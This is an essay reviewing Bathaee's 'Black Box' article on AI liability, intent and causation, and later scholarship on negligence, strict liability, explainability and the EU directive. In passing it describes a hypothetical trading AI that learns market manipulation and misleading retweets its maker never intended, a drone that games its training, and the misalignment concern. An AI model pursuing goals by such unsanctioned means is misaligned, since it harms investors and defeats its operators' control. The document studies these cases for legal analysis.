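# Yavar Bathaee's "Black Box" Article and Its Reception in AI Liability Scholarship

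## What Bathaee argued in 2018

In spring 2018 the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, by Yavar Bathaee, then an associate at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell with a degree in computer science and engineering. The article is about liability for harm caused by AI systems whose behavior nobody, including their makers, can explain or predict. American courts often decide liability by asking what a person intended and what that person could have foreseen. Bathaee argued that both tests fail when an opaque system makes the decisions. He proposed loosening them as systems become less transparent and less closely supervised.

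The argument depends on several legal terms. An intent test bases liability on a person's intentions, knowledge or reasons, and "scienter" is the state of mind that fraud requires. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A negligence claim also requires proximate cause, which limits liability to harm of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Strict liability does not require the injured party to prove fault. Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, liable for the acts of another.

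### Where the opacity comes from

The article deals with machine learning, in which a program works out its own rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. A simple illustration is a program that predicts how fast someone runs a mile:

Predicted mile time = A × height + B × weight + C × age

The program goes through hundreds or thousands of people whose times are known and adjusts A, B and C until its predictions are as close as possible to those times. Anyone can read the finished model and see, for example, that age makes no difference to the prediction if C is zero.

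Bathaee gives two reasons why larger models are harder to understand, one of which is complexity. A deep neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, called artificial neurons, and thousands of them contribute to a decision. No single neuron contains a distinct part of the reasoning. He compares this to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which a beginner can't learn from a written description alone.

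The other is dimensionality. His example is the support vector machine, an older algorithm that sorts cases by drawing a boundary between them. If the task is to tell men from women by height and weight, the boundary is a line on a graph, and the algorithm picks the line that leaves the widest margin between the two groups. A third variable turns the line into a plane. With 17 variables, or 1,000, nobody can picture the boundary, which may also curve. In practice, this is the weaker of his two technical arguments, because a model with a straight boundary still has one weight per variable, like the mile-time formula, and an expert can read the weights without picturing anything.

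The article defines the Black Box Problem as an inability to fully understand an AI system's decision-making and to predict its outputs, and distinguishes strong black boxes from weak ones. With a strong black box, nobody can determine, even through later testing, how the system reached a decision, which information determined the outcome, or how the inputs rank in importance. A weak black box is also opaque, but experts can probe it to get a loose ranking of the inputs by importance. Bathaee concedes that both categories are idealizations and that real systems may show only some of these features.

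### The tests that fail

Bathaee sorts intent tests into three groups. One group, effect intent tests, requires that a person aimed at the unlawful result. Market manipulation is the usual example, since the plaintiff must show that the trader set out to distort prices.

Basis intent tests depend on a person's reasons. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, for example, a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the speaker omits important facts about how he formed it. Suppose a bank uses AI to appraise the houses behind its mortgage-backed securities, and an investor later complains that the appraisals ignored square footage. The bank can reply that it gave the system the square footage, and the investor has no way to show how much weight the system put on it.

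Gatekeeping intent tests bar a claim unless the plaintiff can show intent at the start. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law with a racially unequal impact is unconstitutional only if there is evidence of discriminatory intent. A judge with no discriminatory intent might follow the advice of a sentencing program that learned from biased past sentences. The program has no discriminatory intent either, so a defendant who can point only to unequal results has no case.

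Bathaee divides causation tests into two groups. Conduct-regulating tests, mainly proximate cause, determine how far liability extends. Conduct-nexus tests require a link between the wrong and the injury. He illustrates the second group with an investment fund whose AI buys into a company that lied about a research project. To recover for fraud, the fund must show that it relied on the lie, but with a strong black box nobody can tell whether the project affected the decision. With a weak black box, the fund may still be able to show reliance if it kept a copy of the system as it stood at the time, because an expert can then change the inputs and see how the output changes. Opacity hurts the party that used the AI in this example, though it protects that party in most of his others.

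### The trading program that learned to retweet

The fullest example is a hypothetical trading system built from deep neural networks and given the goal of making money in the stock market. Its maker gives it access to share prices, business news and a Twitter account. Within months it earns a steady profit. It places orders rapidly, completing some and withdrawing others, and has learned to retweet news articles before and after its trades. The maker cannot say what the retweets contribute. Then a stock the system often trades crashes within seconds, and the system profits from the crash. Investors sue under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, an anti-fraud provision, alleging that the withdrawn orders were phantom orders and that the retweets spread false statements.

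The investors must prove scienter, but the maker can answer that he gave the system one lawful goal, profit. He never designed it to retweet or to place phantom orders, and the retweeting surprised him. Because the program has no intent, a court can examine only his. If the system is a weak black box, an expert may be able to identify what sort of tweet influenced it, but not what strategy it followed. The investors might show that the maker was careless to leave the system so unconstrained, but that would not prove he intended to move prices. Bathaee concludes that a test of this kind will almost never result in liability.

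Bathaee argued that foreseeability fails too, because the system derives its strategy from past data and its maker does not know beforehand what it will do. If even the maker cannot foresee the effects, he reasoned, a reasonable person cannot either. I think he drew this conclusion too quickly.

The treatise that Bathaee quotes for the rule refers to foreseeing the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. Someone who gives a profit-seeking program a Twitter account may foresee the danger of misleading posts even if they can't predict any particular retweet.

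The argument about intent is stronger, though a footnote in the article weakens it. A trader who sees his system constantly placing and cancelling orders may suspect spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel. If he then fails to monitor or limit the system, a court may treat him as willfully blind.

The article also uses a real spoofing case as a contrast. Michael Coscia commissioned a program that placed small and large orders on opposite sides of the commodities market at once, to create an illusion of supply and demand. A jury convicted him in November 2015 after a seven-day trial, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017) recounts. He received 36 months in prison, according to Justia's case summary, *United States v. Coscia* (2017), and the Seventh Circuit appeals court affirmed his conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017). The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that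 Coscia had asked for something that would act like "a decoy" and pump the market. Park's program cancelled the large orders after a set time (usually milliseconds), as soon as another trader began to fill them, or once the small orders had gone through. A neural network would have no such instructions to read or for a programmer to explain.

Bathaee overstates the role of Park's testimony when he writes that Coscia's conviction rested on it. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* lists the program's design and the trading record alongside the testimony. Bathaee's own footnote gives Coscia's order-to-fill ratio as 1,600 percent, against 91 percent for other traders. A record like that would still be available as evidence even if the program were a black box. Bathaee answers that a program that spoofed a tenth of the time would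 leave a much less striking record, and its maker could point to hundreds of thousands of legitimate trades.

### Two remedies he rejects

Bathaee objects to legislation that would require AI systems to meet a minimum standard of transparency, because some systems may never be able to meet it. If better performance takes larger networks, and larger networks are harder to understand, the standard would prevent improvement. Regulators would also be choosing between designs, and might push developers toward simpler networks that work less well. Finally, the cost of compliance would favor large firms. His support for this last point is thin, resting mainly on a comparison with founding a bank, which can take a year or more and needs permission from at least two regulators. He does leave room for other rules, such as rules on the care that goes into a design or the constraints on a system's conduct.

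Strict liability gives a maker reason to take precautions and buy insurance. In Bathaee's view, both require the maker to be able to anticipate the harm to some degree, and the maker of a black box cannot. He draws on Yadav's *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), which argued that trading algorithms can go wrong without warning however careful the trader is. He adds that ordinary manufacturers have data on how often their products injure people, but AI developers may not. He also argues that only companies with large balance sheets would risk ruinous claims. Later advocates of explainability duties and strict liability dispute these conclusions.

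### The sliding scale

The alternative is to keep the intent and causation tests but vary them with the system's transparency and the degree of human supervision. For systems that run on their own, Bathaee borrows from agency law, which governs when an employer or other principal answers for someone acting on its behalf. An employer can be liable for its own negligence in hiring, training or supervising a worker. It can also be vicariously liable for wrongs the worker commits within the scope of the job. The article's table of the scheme comes to this:

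| | Transparent system | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision | Ordinary intent and causation tests | Using the system without understanding it bears on intent and foreseeability |
| Less supervision | Relaxed tests; liability for negligent supervision | Broad liability; the creator or user bears the risk of opacity |

Under Bathaee's proposal, the bank using the appraisal system would be liable if it relied on the output unreasonably, for example by ignoring an obvious bias in the data. The user of an opaque autonomous system would have to prove that the system's decisions were justified if a claim depended on the reasons for them. Evidence of negligence would be enough for a claim that depended on an unlawful aim.

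Bathaee argues that when a black box runs unsupervised, the proximate cause question becomes "one of conceivability, not foreseeability". A court would ask whether harm of this sort was a foreseeable result of letting a black box run on its own, rather than whether the maker could have foreseen the particular harm. Bathaee does not define conceivability any further, so the test's effect depends on how courts read it. Almost any accident is conceivable, so under a broad reading proximate cause would barely limit liability. On a narrow reading, the test is ordinary foreseeability applied to the decision to deploy.

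The scheme also brings back some of the strict liability he had rejected. When an autonomous system performs a medical procedure or operates in a highly interconnected market, he would make its creator or user vicariously liable, which he calls "functionally equivalent to a strict liability regime". He had objected only to a blanket rule and allowed that strict liability may work where the risk of loss is great, so he does not flatly contradict himself. But his main complaint was that nobody can guard against harm they cannot foresee, and that is as true of an opaque surgical system as of a harmless one. The exception has to rest on a different idea, that whoever deploys a system they do not understand should bear the loss. He confines that idea to dangerous settings because he thinks a wider rule would discourage useful applications. Even his own example leaves it unclear where the line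 falls, since the stock market looks like a highly interconnected market, yet he returns to the retweeting program while explaining the milder negligence rule.

A second difficulty is that the article's prose and its table define the categories differently. The prose describes the third category as "autonomous but supervised" and applies the negligence rule to it, while the table places that rule under less supervision and only for transparent systems. The two conflict over an opaque trading program that runs by itself while an attentive employee monitors it. Under the prose, its owner is liable only for a lack of reasonable care, but under the table the owner faces either an inquiry into intent or the whole risk, depending on whether monitoring counts as more supervision or less. Bathaee calls the table a general sketch, but a court would have to know which version to apply.

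### How new was the argument?

Bathaee acknowledged in a footnote that others had noticed friction between AI and legal doctrine, but said he knew of nobody who had examined the difficulties at length or offered a broader solution. That claim is reasonable for his account of intent across securities, antitrust and constitutional law, but not for causation. Even on intent, Yadav had already examined that standard, along with negligence and strict liability, for trading algorithms and found all three inadequate.

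Two years earlier, Scherer (2016) had devoted a section of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published in the same journal, to autonomy, foreseeability and causation. One of its examples is C-Path, a cancer pathology program that found, contrary to prevailing medical opinion, that the tissue around a breast tumor was a better guide to prognosis than the cancer cells themselves. Scherer warned that courts might treat what a system learns after release as a superseding cause (a later event that relieves the original wrongdoer of liability), which could leave victims uncompensated. The article also proposes a broader solution in which a new agency would certify AI systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would be liable only for negligence, while makers of uncertified ones would face strict liability. The discussion of foreseeability is only about four pages long and does not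 work through intent tests as Bathaee does.

Kowert (2017) discussed the superseding-cause worry in more detail in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a Note in the *Texas Law Review*, and concluded that it would seldom protect developers completely. Many courts now ask only whether the harm falls within the range of risks that made the conduct negligent. In *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a 1980 New York case, a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, knocking a worker into a container of boiling liquid. The court held that the contractor need not have anticipated the precise manner of the accident and left foreseeability to the jury. Kowert argued that, by the same reasoning, a developer could not escape liability by saying that nobody knew exactly how the software would respond to misuse. Bathaee cites neither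 Kowert nor Scherer.

Kowert also discussed breach, where courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm, and comparative fault, under which a jury divides responsibility by percentages. Developers might argue that they could prevent such accidents only by giving up learning systems altogether. Kowert expected that argument to fail, as a similar one had failed for the maker of an oral polio vaccine. The Note's examples mostly involve a person who misuses or provokes the system, such as a man who knocks a delivery drone out of the sky with a baseball. They therefore do not settle the case of a program that goes wrong unprompted, but they do weaken the claim that unpredictability defeats proximate cause. Read narrowly, the conceivability test that Bathaee proposed as a reform is close to what Kowert had already described as the trend in American courts.

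## Does opacity defeat intent and causation? Scholars for and against

Some works cite Bathaee's article only in passing. *Legal Dispositionism and Artificially-Intelligent Attributions*, published in *Legal Studies*, cites it in a footnote as a source of further examples. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) cites it in two notes only to support the point that large models are hard to understand. In a third note, Herbosch disputes Bathaee's claim that causation becomes a problem when a system's creators and users cannot foresee its decisions.

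The strongest argument that opacity defeats fault-based liability comes from Selbst (2020), who does not cite Bathaee. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* reaches a conclusion about negligence similar to Bathaee's, but through different reasoning. Selbst disagrees with Bathaee about foreseeability and is closer to Bathaee's critics on that question.

### Errors that care cannot catch

Selbst writes about people who use AI to help them make decisions, such as doctors, financial advisers and network security staff. Holding them liable for negligence makes sense only if more care could have prevented the harm.

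Some AI errors are easy to recognize. When a self-driving car's vision software misidentifies a dog, bus or crosswalk, anyone watching can tell. But people usually buy decision tools to find patterns that they can't find themselves. The law limits liability to foreseeable harm partly because people can know and process only so much, and sellers promote AI as a way to overcome those human limits. Selbst therefore considers it "almost tautological" that the errors of such tools will be unforeseeable.

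Suppose a diagnostic tool tells a doctor that her patient has a rare disease she had not considered. She cannot reliably check the diagnosis against her own knowledge, because the tool is most useful where it goes beyond what she knows. She may learn that the diagnosis was wrong only when the patient gets worse. If the tool recommends a personalized treatment, she may never learn whether it was wrong, since nobody can know how the patient would have done on a different treatment.

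If the tool makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, using it is probably reasonable, and the doctor is not negligent for missing an error that no human could have detected. A court could hold her liable anyway, but that would in effect be strict liability. Selbst thinks courts are unlikely to want that, so the patient would receive no compensation.

In one of the article's hypotheticals, a hospital misdiagnoses 10 percent of its cancer screenings, and an AI tool cuts the figure to 5 percent. Machines make different mistakes from people, so doctors would have correctly diagnosed most of the patients in that 5 percent. Those patients are worse off because of the tool, but their claims against the doctors who used it fail since using it was reasonable, not for lack of causation.

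The choice between strict liability and no liability is too stark, as some of Selbst's own evidence suggests. His article includes a proposal by W. Nicholson Price II, a health law scholar, that would let doctors follow a low-risk recommendation, such as extra monitoring, without special testing of the AI. Doctors would need some validation of the system before giving a powerful drug on its advice, and they could never prescribe thalidomide to a pregnant woman. A doctor can follow rules like these without knowing how the tool works. Experience with a tool also helps. Staff at Duke's hospitals developed new intuitions about a sepsis-detection tool as they worked with it.

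Selbst accepts that such measures would leave fewer patients without a remedy, but doubts that negligence law will adapt quickly enough unless legislation makes AI more transparent and interpretable. Companies keep information about failures secret, and a tool may behave differently in each hospital because it learns from local data. By the time courts have decided what counts as reasonable use, the technology may have changed.

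Automation doesn't always protect the user from liability, either. In March 2018 an Uber car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, and prosecutors later charged the safety driver with criminal negligence. People are bad at monitoring a machine for long periods and then taking over at short notice. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control.

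The doctor in these examples would fall into the closely supervised, black-box category of Bathaee's sliding scale. Under his proposal, her use of a system she did not understand would be relevant to intent and foreseeability. Selbst's argument exposes a weakness in that rule, because using a tool without understanding it may be the careful choice if the tool saves lives by finding patterns that doctors don't understand.

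### What must the defendant foresee?

Under American negligence law, foreseeability may concern the category of harm, the specific risk or the particular plaintiff, depending on the issue. Selbst considers all three and finds that they remain foreseeable when decision tools are used. For example, a misdiagnosis made with such a tool injures patients in the same ways as any other misdiagnosis.

The article illustrates the point with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves was so strange that an expert took it for a mistake. But the program was still playing Go, and it did not try to avoid losing by doing something outside the game, such as disrupting the match.

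Selbst describes a system that behaved more strangely, a drone that engineers were training to fly to the center of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back to the middle, so it learned to head for the edge. A human operator told to head for the edge would have ignored the instruction. Bathaee's trading program has no operator to screen its decisions, so it resembles the drone more than the diagnostic tool. Selbst's reassurance about specific risks does not cover it, although the point about categories of harm still might.

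Selbst nevertheless treats AI errors as unforeseeable in practice, because treating them as foreseeable would mean strict liability for all of them. This argument concerns what users can reasonably do to prevent errors, and it does not support Bathaee's claim that proximate cause fails.

Herbosch makes the point about categories directly against Bathaee, arguing that existing systems perform particular tasks and that their typical failures, such as faulty analyses and car crashes, are easy to foresee. Bathaee's objection might hold for artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost anything a person can. Herbosch's reply works well for a tumor classifier but is weaker for an agent that can browse the web, write code and send messages, because such an agent can cause many more kinds of harm. Herbosch and Selbst acknowledge that the category of harm may become harder to foresee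 as AI becomes more general. But Selbst also notes that, paradoxically, courts may treat more of what a system does as foreseeable once people know it could do anything at all.

In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) identifies the difficult cases as those in which a system pursues different goals from the ones people gave it. Experts warn about this problem, known as misalignment, but can't say what form it will take in a given product. Whether the behavior is foreseeable therefore depends on how broadly the court describes the risk. A trading program that pursues profit by improper means is foreseeable, while one that learns to retweet news articles around its trades may not be.

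The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, leaves this choice to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts, often a jury. Lior favors a broad description because AI companies know about misalignment and release their products anyway. Under a narrow description, they could use the unpredictability of their own systems as a defense in every case.

That is a good reason to reject the narrowest descriptions, but Lior takes it too far. She cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of an AI that mines the earth to make paperclips to show that catastrophic harm from AI is foreseeable. If a court can describe the risk that broadly, every harm from AI is foreseeable and proximate cause no longer limits liability. Bathaee's undefined conceivability test has the same flaw.

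Lior also proposes a route to liability that does not depend on foreseeability. Under respondeat superior, the rule that makes employers vicariously liable, an employer is not liable for what a worker does on a purely personal errand. Lior argues that an AI agent has no personal errands, so whoever has the most control over it should be liable for everything it does. Bathaee reserved vicarious liability for dangerous settings, but Lior's version has no such limit. It would compensate more victims, but it amounts to strict liability, which is a large change to propose while arguing that existing doctrine is adequate.

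Herbosch's account of reasonable care stays closer to ordinary negligence and offers a way out of Selbst's dilemma. It relies on the Learned Hand test, from a 1947 case, which weighs precautions against likely harm and which Kowert also discussed. The test applies both to the decision to adopt a system and to the decision to keep using it. A hospital might reasonably adopt a diagnostic tool and later become negligent by ignoring a run of bad results, even if no doctor could have spotted the error in any one scan.

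### When nobody can prove the cause

A negligence plaintiff must show that the harm was foreseeable and that it would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. Herbosch accepts that the second requirement is difficult to meet with AI. Even a well-trained system makes mistakes, so a victim may be unable to show which of a badly trained system's mistakes came from the bad training.

Courts already face this problem in medical malpractice. Suppose a patient would have had a 40 percent chance of survival with prompt treatment, but a negligent delay reduced it to 10 percent and the patient died. The family cannot show that the delay more likely than not caused the death, because the patient would probably have died anyway. Some courts allow compensation for the reduced chance of survival under a doctrine called loss of chance.

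The same reasoning can work for AI without anyone examining how the model works inside. Suppose a well-trained tool misses four tumors in every hundred, and a badly trained one misses the same four and one more. A patient whose tumor the badly trained tool missed has a one-in-five chance of being the extra case. That is too low to meet the ordinary standard of proof, but a court that compensated for lost chances could award a fifth of the damages. If the bad training had more than doubled the number of misses, the patient would meet the ordinary standard.

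Real systems are unlikely to differ so neatly, and the calculation requires error rates that the plaintiff may not have. Herbosch suggests that the duty of care should include keeping records of a system's performance. Without them, a developer or user would find it harder to prove that it had been careful.

The larger obstacle is that courts apply these doctrines mainly to medical malpractice. Herbosch concedes that victims in other fields will struggle to recover damages, and proposes either extending the medical approach or shifting the burden of proof to the defendant. The comparison therefore shows that courts can handle uncertain causation, but not that they currently do so for most people AI might harm.

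Herbosch would also classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would often make the developer strictly liable. This reclassification would change the outcome of many cases, although the article presents its proposals as targeted refinements of tort law.

Kim (2023), a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, gives a different account of why causation is difficult in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*. Kim traces the main problem to "highly distributed causation between human conduct and harm". A machine learning system's output depends on its data, its algorithms, the surrounding software and the setting in which people use it, and different people may be responsible for each. Kim argues that calling the system autonomous draws attention away from these people, so that lawmakers underestimate how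 much people can do to prevent harm and courts fail to hold anyone responsible.

Kim adds that the relationship between a system's inputs and outputs is known and deterministic. This does little to answer Bathaee, because a neural network can follow fixed mathematical rules and still be a black box in his sense if nobody can interpret its calculations.

The point about multiple contributors is more useful, but Bathaee's main example does not show it because one person builds and runs the trading program. If the developer had bought the model from one company and the news feed from another, the investors would also have to work out whose choices led to the retweets. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) identifies both difficulties in health care, where opaque and unforeseeable systems fit poorly into traditional liability rules, and the doctors and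 organizations that use them have separate but related legal duties.

Lior suggests market share liability for cases in which the victim cannot identify the company responsible. The doctrine divides damages among manufacturers according to their share of the market. Courts developed it for DES, a drug whose harmful effects appeared years after patients took it, and have been reluctant to use it elsewhere. It could help a victim who does not know which company's product caused the injury, but it would not help much if several companies contributed to one product and the question is which of them was careless.

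### Intent without a mind behind it

The replies so far concern tort law, mostly negligence, so they largely don't address Bathaee's argument about intent. He extended that argument in *Artificial Intelligence Opinion Liability* (*Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, 2020). Courts often decide whether an opinion is misleading by asking whether the speaker believed it, and an opinion from a black box may not reflect anyone's beliefs. Kim lists the 2020 article among proposals for strict liability, which Bathaee had rejected as a general rule in 2018.

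Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argued in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021) that self-learning trading programs might manipulate prices without instructions to do so, and that opacity could undermine market abuse laws that depend on intent and causation. They also considered tacit collusion, in which programs learn to coordinate without an agreement between their owners. This case is harder for an intent test than Bathaee's trader, because the harmful conduct emerges from several programs at once.

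Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, agree with Bathaee that AI programs lack intentions and that rules based on intent might therefore shield their use from liability. They propose holding the people who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards, such as a duty of reasonable care or strict liability, rather than adjusting the intent test to the system's transparency. Another option is to presume that people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions.

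Ayres and Balkin use defamation as one example. A public figure who sues for libel in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Nobody can prove this about a language model. They argue that the rule exists to protect people's freedom to discuss public issues, which a program does not exercise. They would treat a false statement from a model more like a defective product, and ask whether the companies involved had taken steps such as installing filters.

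This is a persuasive description of the model, but a less persuasive one of the companies behind it. Liability could make them block true statements about public figures along with false ones, which would restrict public discussion. Ayres and Balkin do not address this objection in their short blog post.

### The retweeting trader under two other approaches

Under Herbosch's approach, the investors in Bathaee's example would sue the maker for negligence, arguing that misleading posts were a foreseeable kind of harm. They could also point to a cheap precaution, letting the program read Twitter but not post. The maker might reply that the retweets may help the program earn its profits. But since he can't say what they contribute, he would have trouble showing that the precaution was too expensive.

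The investors would then have to show that the program's conduct caused the crash, and the stock might have fallen anyway. The loss-of-chance doctrine would probably not help them, because courts mostly limit it to medical cases. Their losses are also purely financial, and Selbst notes that some states bar tort claims for such losses. Even a successful negligence claim would not establish securities fraud, which still requires scienter.

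Under Ayres and Balkin's approach to the fraud claim, the court would ask whether the maker had taken reasonable steps to prevent manipulation. The evidence of carelessness that failed to prove intent in Bathaee's account could then be enough, though the investors would still need to link the program's conduct to their losses. They would also need a change in the law, because a court cannot simply replace scienter with reasonable care. The proposal supports Bathaee's view that the present intent test is inadequate, but offers a different solution.

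### Particular harm or general risk

Scholars disagree about whether proximate cause requires a defendant to be able to foresee the particular harm or only the general kind of risk. Bathaee's claim that foreseeability fails depends on the first reading. Kowert, Herbosch and Lior all favor the second, and Selbst accepts it as an account of current doctrine. The second reading is more convincing, but it leaves open how broadly a court should describe the risk. For the trading program, "misleading posts that move share prices" seems about right, while "financial harm from AI" would cover almost anything.

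Bathaee already concedes most of this in his sliding scale. His conceivability test for unsupervised black boxes depends on the sort of harm rather than the particular harm, which is close to what his critics say the law already requires.

The concession does not apply to intent, because describing the risk more broadly does not change what the maker of the trading program intended.

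## Explainability duties, strict liability and the EU debate

When victims can't prove intent or causation, lawmakers can require AI systems to be explainable or impose strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault. Bathaee rejected both approaches. He thought a minimum transparency standard would hold back better systems, put regulators in charge of design and favor large firms. He also thought strict liability would do little good where the maker could not anticipate the harm.

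### Explanations on demand

In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Deeks (2019) proposed that judges demand explanations case by case instead of waiting for a statute. The explanation would depend on who needs it. A court reviewing a federal agency's rule might want to know what data a model used and how often it is wrong, while a defendant facing a longer sentence might want to know which facts about him raised his risk score.

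Some methods explain a model's output without examining its internal workings. A tester can run the model again with one fact changed, making the defendant ten years older or removing an arrest, and see whether the score changes. A tester can also build a simpler "surrogate" model that imitates the original. Researchers did this with a black box that predicted diabetes risk, and their decision tree showed which factors mattered, such as cholesterol and nicotine dependence. Deeks suggests that a court could use a surrogate in a product liability case about a self-driving car.

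This approach avoids several of Bathaee's objections, because developers don't have to meet a fixed standard before releasing a system and regulators don't choose between designs. Some of the burden would return if developers built in explanations for fear of being sued. Deeks also concedes that explainability can reduce accuracy and expose trade secrets.

Deeks's proposal does not solve the problem of systems that nobody can explain. Bathaee had already described changing the inputs as a test for weak black boxes, and by his definition it fails on strong ones. Judges then need a rule for cases where no explanation is available. Deeks suggests that courts might defer less to a government agency's decision if it is based on a vendor's black box. The equivalent in a private lawsuit would be to rule against the party that relied on the unexplained decision, which is close to how Bathaee's sliding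 scale treats opaque systems that operate autonomously.

Judges also have to insist on explanations. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant challenged his sentence because the judge had consulted COMPAS, a proprietary program that rated him likely to reoffend. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence and required only that future reports to judges include a warning about the program's limitations. One justice noted that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Deeks is puzzled that courts have not demanded more explanation, and suggests that trade secrets and judges' lack of confidence with the technology are partly to blame.

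Selbst wants interpretable AI for a different reason. Negligence law depends on errors being ones that a careful person could catch. If a doctor can see that a tool based its diagnosis on a mislabeled blood test, she can disregard the diagnosis. But if the tool relied on a correlation that medicine has never studied, the explanation may not help her. Selbst's argument is a reason to accept some loss of performance, but it does not show that the loss would be small.

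None of this helps much to establish intent, because an explanation of the trading program's decisions would not prove that its maker meant to deceive anyone.

### Does opacity buy accuracy?

Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, dispute the idea that opaque systems perform better. They quote Bathaee as one of the writers who assume a trade-off between performance and understandability, although the quoted sentence states only that people may never truly understand how a trained program reaches its decisions. The attribution is still fair, because his objection to transparency standards depends on the claim that better performance requires larger, less understandable networks.

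Garrett, a law professor, and Rudin, a computer scientist, point out that a complicated learning process can produce a very simple model. In one case, the finished model predicted that a person would be rearrested within two years if any of these was true:

- The person had more than three prior crimes.
- The person was male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person was aged 21 to 23 and had two or three prior crimes.

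Everyone else was predicted not to be rearrested. This rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, which may use up to 137 inputs.

Garrett and Rudin also argue that criminal justice data are full of errors, and that people can catch them more easily in a model they can read. One of their examples is software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyze mixtures of DNA. After a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the code, concerns emerged about the software's accuracy and the office stopped using it. This example is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Garrett and Rudin distinguish a transparent model, whose formula is available, from an interpretable one, whose calculations people can follow. Bathaee's Black Box Problem is mainly about interpretability.

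They would require the government to justify any use of a black box in a criminal case, and expect that it rarely could. The rule is less rigid than the minimum standard Bathaee opposed, because the government may still try to prove that an opaque system is worth using. It also applies only to the government as a customer rather than to a whole industry, although companies that sell to the police and courts would bear some of the cost.

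Their evidence is strong for predictions based on a short list of facts about a person. It does not extend easily to images, sound and text, where they say neural networks are particularly useful. Facial recognition, one of the police technologies they discuss, relies on images. Bathaee's objection therefore remains plausible for a trading program that reads the news, but it is weak for the sentencing program in his own example.

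Because the sentencing rule above is readable, that defendant could see that it treats young men differently from young women and challenge it on that ground. He would still have trouble challenging a readable rule that counted past arrests if the police had arrested more people of his race. The rule would not mention race, so under *Washington v. Davis* he would need evidence of discriminatory intent.

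### Insuring against harm nobody can foresee

In his main argument against strict liability, Bathaee conflates predicting individual accidents with predicting how many will occur. A car insurer cannot predict which customers will crash, but it can estimate how many will and set prices accordingly.

The same can be true of an opaque system. Suppose hospitals use a diagnostic tool on 100,000 patients a year, and it injures 20 of them at an average cost of $500,000. Under strict liability the maker would pay $10 million a year, or $100 per patient, which it could add to the price. If another $2 million of testing would prevent a quarter of the injuries, the maker would save $2.5 million in liability and should do the testing, even if it does not know why the tool failed any particular patient.

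Courts can also reason from failure rates. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes *Boston Scientific*, a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from product groups with unusually high failure rates. The EU's Court of Justice held that such devices could count as defective without proof that the one in a particular patient was faulty.

Bathaee's point about missing data is a better argument. A new system has no injury record, and one that keeps learning may behave differently next year. Insurance is even harder when failures happen together. If every hospital uses the same model, one bad update could injure patients everywhere at once. A trading program might earn steady profits for years and then contribute to a crash that costs more than its maker could pay. His argument is therefore strongest for highly interconnected markets, which are among the few settings where he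 would accept something equivalent to strict liability.

*Black Box as a Justification for Strict Liability for AI-Related Damage* (Cvetković, 2025) treats opacity as a reason for strict liability. It draws on Bathaee's distinction between strong and weak black boxes, and also cites his concern that strict liability would leave AI development to large corporations. Serbian law already imposes strict liability for dangerous objects and activities, which can include explosives or a badly placed ladder. It also presumes causation unless the defendant disproves it. Cvetković argues that courts could apply these rules to AI, especially to strong black boxes.

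One of his reasons is that fault is psychological and AI has no psychology, which he says makes fault-based liability untenable. This is unconvincing because the fault that matters belongs to the people who build and use the system. His better reason is that victims often can't find out what went wrong. But while opacity makes harm difficult to prove, it doesn't make a system dangerous. A music recommender may be as opaque as a surgical robot, so a court would need some reason other than opacity to apply strict liability to it, as it would to explosives.

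Cvetković accepts that strict liability has limits. He thinks a blanket rule for high-risk AI would often be excessive, since a robot vacuum cleaner is much less dangerous than an industrial robot. He also thinks strict liability is poorly suited to purely financial losses, and mentions a sliding scale as a possible compromise.

He also discusses the objection that strict liability could treat machines and people unequally. If a robot injures a patient, its maker or operator might be strictly liable, while a surgeon who caused the same injury would be liable only for negligence. This could discourage hospitals from adopting a safer machine. Strict liability would, however, compensate the patients in Selbst's cancer-screening example, whom the tool misdiagnosed even though their doctors used it reasonably. A public compensation fund could pay them without putting the cost on developers, but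 developers might then take less care.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two laws. One would update the EU's rules on defective products, which impose strict liability. The other, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), would make fault-based claims easier to prove. The Commission argued that AI's complexity, autonomy and opacity (which it called the "black box" effect) could make it difficult or prohibitively expensive for victims to prove their case.

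That resembles Bathaee's diagnosis, but the shared phrase does not show that he influenced the proposal. Where the Commission sets out the problem, it cites a business survey, its own earlier papers and European Parliament resolutions, but not Bathaee. The phrase was already familiar, and Frank Pasquale had published a well-known book, *The Black Box Society*, in 2015.

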